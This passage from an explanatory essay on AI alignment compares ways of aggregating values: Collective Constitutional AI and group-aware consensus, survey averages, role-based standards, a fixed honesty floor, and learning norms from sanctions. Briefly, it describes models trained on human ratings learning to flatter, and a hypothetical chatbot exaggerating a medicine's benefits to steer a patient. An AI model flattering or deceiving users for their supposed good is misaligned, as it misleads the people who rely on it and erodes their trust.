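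They also wanted the norms to represent both vulnerable groups and the dominant one, which is difficult. Suppose a nursing home has 60 staff and 40 residents, and a care robot saves time by entering residents' bedrooms without knocking. If 55 staff and 10 residents approve, 65% of the community supports the practice, but 30 of the 40 people whose bedrooms the robot enters object. The robot's designer could appeal to a right to privacy here, but no human right settles how bluntly the robot should discuss a diagnosis. For that question, she needs another way to weigh the residents' views against the staff's.

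### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the American public to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The organisers used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written list of principles, called a constitution. The model criticises its own answers against the principles, and developers train it on the results. More usually, crowdworkers compare answers and the model learns from their choices. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than crowdworkers' choices. The organisers gave a similar reason for choosing Constitutional AI in the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*.

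Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, published the full method and results. The exercise had five steps:

1. The organisers recruited about 1,000 American adults (DailyAI gives the number as 1,094). According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the sample was roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography.
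2. On Polis, an open-source platform for online deliberation, participants voted on existing rules or added their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 35 each, so most people never voted on most of the statements.
3. Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers selected statements with support in both groups.
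4. The researchers combined similar statements and rewrote them as principles.
5. They trained a model on the resulting constitution and compared it with one trained on a constitution that Anthropic had written itself.

The public agreed with Anthropic's constitution in some areas and differed in others. Huang and colleagues found that the model trained on the public's principles was less biased than the one trained on Anthropic's across nine social dimensions, such as age, religion and disability, and did equally well on other tasks. A typical test of such bias describes two people and asks which of them did something, without giving enough information to tell. A biased model picks the person who fits a stereotype instead of saying that the answer is unknown.

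These results show that public input does not have to make a model worse. They are weaker evidence that the model reflects the participants' values, since a model can be good at mathematics and free of stereotypes without following most of the rules people voted for. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle in its constitution. It also describes an earlier study in which a few general principles about the good of humanity were enough to make a model relatively harmless, although specific principles gave finer control. The lower bias may therefore have come from a handful of the public's rules, while the others had little effect.

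The sample also limits what the votes can show. A religious group that makes up 1% of Americans would have had about 11 members among the participants, and the organisers did not balance the sample by religion. People outside the United States could not vote, although they would use any chatbot that Anthropic offered worldwide.

In 2024 Anthropic added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. OpenAI published a similar exercise in August 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contested questions, compared their preferences with its *Model Spec*, and revised parts of the document where the two differed. Participants had mostly agreed with the document already. Like Anthropic, OpenAI treated the public's views as advice and decided which ones to act on.

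### Group-aware consensus

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the 2023 process as "a kind of rule by the majority", because principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. That description is only partly fair, since the researchers selected statements using a score called group-aware consensus. They calculated the share of each opinion group that agreed with a statement and multiplied the shares together, so a statement that one group strongly rejected would score badly even if most participants liked it.

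Suppose that 100 people fall into a group of 90 and a group of 10, and everyone votes on three rules.

| Rule | Agree in the group of 90 | Agree in the group of 10 | Agree overall | Group-aware score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 (94%) | 2 (20%) | 87% | 0.19 |
| B | 75 (83%) | 8 (80%) | 83% | 0.67 |
| C | 30 (33%) | 10 (100%) | 40% | 0.33 |

Rule A wins on a plain count of votes, but rule B has a much higher group-aware score. Members of the small group have much more influence on that score, because one more vote from them raises their group's share by ten percentage points, compared with about one point in the large group.

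The published method also smooths the shares so that a few votes are not treated as conclusive. A common way is to add one imaginary vote for the rule and one against it in each group. If only one member of the small group had voted on a rule and had voted no, the group's share would be a third instead of zero, and the rule could still be chosen. In the example, smoothing changes rule A's score to 0.23 and rule B's to 0.62, so B still wins.

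The result depends much more on how the groups are drawn. Suppose the same 100 people are divided by region into two groups of 50, each including members of the old small group. If rule A wins 43 votes in one region and 44 in the other, it scores 0.76. Rule B, with 41 and 42, scores 0.69. Rule A is now ahead, although nobody has changed their mind. The problem is the same as with the town and the district, except that here the boundary determines which rule wins.

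Polis groups people who vote alike, which avoids an arbitrary choice of region or race. But it can miss a minority whose members agree with their neighbours on most questions. The shopkeeper with a different day of rest might vote like everyone else on honesty, privacy and politeness. If only one rule among hundreds matters to her faith, Polis would probably not put her in a separate group, and her objection would count as one dissenting vote in a large group.

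Rule C shows a further weakness. The whole small group wants it, perhaps because it protects them from insults, but most of the large group does not, so its group-aware score is well below rule B's. The method is therefore better at stopping a majority from imposing a rule on a minority than at giving a minority a protection that the majority opposes. The principle about disability rights was easier to adopt because other participants supported it too.

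### What a national average hides

To test whether a model suits a particular country, researchers often use existing surveys such as the World Values Survey, in which people in many countries answer the same questions. They ask the model a question from the survey, sometimes telling it to answer as someone from that country would. They then convert its answer to a number and measure how far it is from the country's average, with a smaller distance meaning a better cultural fit.

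Countries with very different opinions can have the same average. Suppose people rate how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10. In one country, half the people answer 5 and half answer 6. In another, half answer 1 and half answer 10. Both averages are 5.5, so a model that always gives a middling answer closely matches both, even though nobody in the second country holds a middling view.

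A researcher can avoid this mistake by comparing the whole spread of answers. Under an approach called distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer about as often as the population does. This is useful for predicting survey results but is a strange way to give advice. In the second country, a woman who asked whether she could decently leave her husband would be told, at random, that divorce is always wrong or that it is always acceptable. The spread still would not show whether wives and husbands disagreed. As in Saudi Arabia, people may also misjudge one another's views or hide their own.

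Many studies are also vague about whose values they mean. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, searched more than 37,000 abstracts in computational linguistics and selected 281 papers on making AI behaviour socially desirable. The most common label for a paper's goal was "underspecified", and papers often failed to define the population whose judgements they used. Annotators labelled the papers from titles and abstracts alone, so some papers may be clearer in the main text. But the researchers also read every paper on values, morals and culture closely, and found that these papers rarely used social theory to justify their choice of methods.

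Dönmez and Falenska separate values, which are broad priorities such as equality, from norms, which tell people how to behave in a particular role or setting. People in two countries can care equally about respect for the old and still disagree about whether an adult daughter may contradict her father in public. A chatbot that matched both countries' averages on respect could still give the daughter bad advice in one of them.

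In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) doubts that surveys and behavioural data can capture values at all. Her example is Clifford Geertz's study of cockfights in Bali, where men staked large sums at even odds on a bird that was visibly outmatched. An economist with only the betting records might conclude that the men were reckless with money. Geertz found that they were betting to support their allies and save face. A model trained only on the records would miss that such a bet could express loyalty.

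Schmer-Galunder wants affected communities to have more authority over what their practices mean. She admits that anthropological fieldwork, which takes one to three years, is impractical for training AI. Fieldwork also has weaknesses that surveys were meant to correct. Women could not take part in the cockfights, so a fieldworker who relied on the men at the ring would hear little of what their wives thought about the money. A survey that asked the wives could at least show that they disagreed.

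### Standards for a role

Some researchers think adding up preferences is the wrong goal, however good the data. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. This is a contractualist view, like the one Scharding and Warren took from Scanlon.

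They argue in part that what a person likes differs from what he thinks a system ought to do. A voter may enjoy an answer that flatters his party and still think that a search engine should be neutral. If developers record only which answer he prefers, they mistake his taste for a judgement about how search engines should behave. People also change their preferences, and may misreport them to influence the result. For example, someone who slightly prefers a rule has a reason to claim she cares about it deeply.

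Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favor many AI systems, each with its own standards, over a single set of values for all of humanity. The people affected by an AI homework tutor are mainly pupils, parents and teachers, who could plausibly agree that it should explain a problem before giving the answer, without first agreeing about religion or divorce. This is an advantage over asking what a whole nation values, but the advantage is smaller for a general-purpose chatbot, because nearly everyone could claim a stake in it.

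Kazeev and Phan object that an agreement among people with bad values may endorse those values. If most of the parties think women should obey their husbands, a negotiated standard for a marriage adviser could reflect that view. A contractualist could answer by giving each wife a veto like Scharding and Warren's. The veto protects her less if she negotiates in front of her husband, or if developers treat the majority's agreement as close enough to unanimity.

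### A floor that no vote can lower

Kazeev and Phan would make the fixed minimum of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness described earlier non-negotiable. Their main argument is that people reward AI for behaviour they would not choose on reflection. Most people say they want the truth, but people rating answers tend to prefer ones that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings learns to flatter. On this view, the fixed minimum matches what people want more closely than their ratings do.

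They also deny that the problem is confined to poor or undemocratic countries. In a 2023 European survey, 68% of respondents agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. As with the figures on *wasta*, this does not mean that respondents approve of these methods, but a model that learned to give practical local advice could easily turn their belief into a recommendation.

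Of the four standards, competence is the aim, and the other three limit how a system may pursue it. For instance, a patient might be more likely to take a useful medicine if the chatbot exaggerated its benefits. Kazeev and Phan would forbid the exaggeration even if it improved his health, because a system allowed to give up honesty for good outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good. The chatbot could still tell him the truth kindly, or decline to answer.

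Critics might say that four standards chosen by researchers have less legitimacy than rules that people voted for. Kazeev and Phan reply that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that ordinary training on human ratings is hardly democratic because it reflects whichever raters a company could afford. This is a persuasive argument against relying on crowdworkers' ratings, but a less persuasive one against a public vote with a proper sample. Kazeev and Phan do want developers to publish each version of the minimum standards with its reasons and let affected communities challenge it.

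Another objection is that the minimum is a Western invention. Kazeev and Phan accept that their defence of it comes from a particular tradition, but they argue that each standard has a test other than popularity. For example, a claim is accurate if it matches reality, and advice is competent if it leads to the outcome the user wanted. By contrast, they think views about gender roles have no such external test.

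That contrast creates a problem for their theory. They let a model adapt to local opinion on any question that has no external test, provided neither side requires it to break the minimum. Suppose a father asks whether his daughter should aim for a senior job, in a country where most people think women should not hold one and no law addresses the question. If gender roles have no external test, the model could apparently advise against it. Kazeev and Phan clearly do not want this result, but they could not rule it out by calling the advice incompetent if the father, like the husband who wants obedience, got the outcome he hoped for.

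Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI to help people live well, and they think users and communities should be able to decide what a system aims at. Without that control, they argue, even a well-meant system can become paternalistic. They also want safety limits, so they do not defend satisfying every preference. Their proposal suits a person who chooses a stricter or gentler assistant for himself. It is less clear what should happen when a community chooses one for all its members, because a dissenter may experience that choice as the kind of imposition that Laukkonen and colleagues oppose.

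### Learning from what a community punishes

A newcomer to a workplace usually learns its norms by watching what people do and how they react to her, rather than by taking a survey. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue that norms depend on this kind of social approval and disapproval, which they call sanctioning. They define a behaviour as normative if people in a large group conventionally encourage it or discourage the alternative.

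Leibo and colleagues think that societies work because they have ways of settling conflicts, even though their members want different things. On this view, a chatbot would learn what is acceptable in a particular setting, such as a comedy forum or a kindergarten, without needing to discover what everyone secretly agrees on. It could also pick up unwritten rules that a survey would not cover, such as how long to wait before interrupting.

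But sanctions can sustain a rule that few people privately support, and Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions can also stabilise bad behaviour. The people who punish may be a small, powerful part of the community. If managers at a firm freeze out anyone who complains about the exclusion of women, a system that learned perfectly from sanctions would learn not to complain.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested whether language models can learn norms in this way. They invented 48 arbitrary rules, such as including a smiley face or writing "brimble" in place of "because", so that a model could not simply remember the rule from its training. Each test worked as follows:

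1. Two AI agents that knew the rule, and a newcomer that did not, discussed difficult multiple-choice questions.
2. If the newcomer's message followed the rule, the others shared their reasoning, which helped it to answer correctly.
3. If the message broke the rule, they replied only "No response." and never explained why.
4. The newcomer could use earlier discussions to work out what the others required.

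A newcomer with only a memory of the last ten discussions mostly failed, even with a stronger model. It did much better with a "normative module", which edited its messages to fit the group. The researchers tried four designs for the module, including one that only imitated the other agents' messages and one that compared accepted messages with rejected ones.

Success still varied widely. Modules that used Gemma 4 31B followed the rules 68.5% of the time on average, compared with about 35% for those that used Qwen3 8B or GPT-5 Nano. Small changes in a rule could matter as much as the model. With one design, Qwen followed a rule to begin with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time but less than 2% of the time when the word was "zorbax", although a person who had learned the first rule would hardly find the second one harder.

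In the next experiment, the other agents also had personal habits that nobody enforced. For example, the group might require a smiley face, while one agent wrote everything in lower case and another used a lot of exclamation marks. The newcomers copied the habits along with the rule, and those that followed the rule best also copied the most habits. Comparing accepted and rejected messages reduced the copying but did not stop it. In one case, a module correctly identified a symbol that the group required, but listed another symbol and two irrelevant words as equally compulsory.

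Copying a harmless habit may be sensible when a newcomer does not know what matters, and young children do it too. Wynn and colleagues therefore tested copying that would interfere with the task. They limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. They told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but the models kept copying and often ran out of room for the answer or the required rule. With Gemma 4 31B, accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half.

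Wynn and colleagues conclude that current models imitate behaviour without identifying which parts a community enforces. The experiment supports this for the models they tested, but the newcomer was a small model, and larger ones might separate rules from habits better. There were also only two other agents, which gave the newcomer little basis for telling a group's norm from one member's quirk. And the rules were deliberately meaningless, whereas a person joining a real community can often guess that a rule about insults matters more than someone's taste for exclamation marks.

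The mistake would still matter outside the laboratory. An AI assistant that copied whatever it saw might tell a newcomer to the lunches at Imelda's Inn that she had to come, although the friends there have no such norm.
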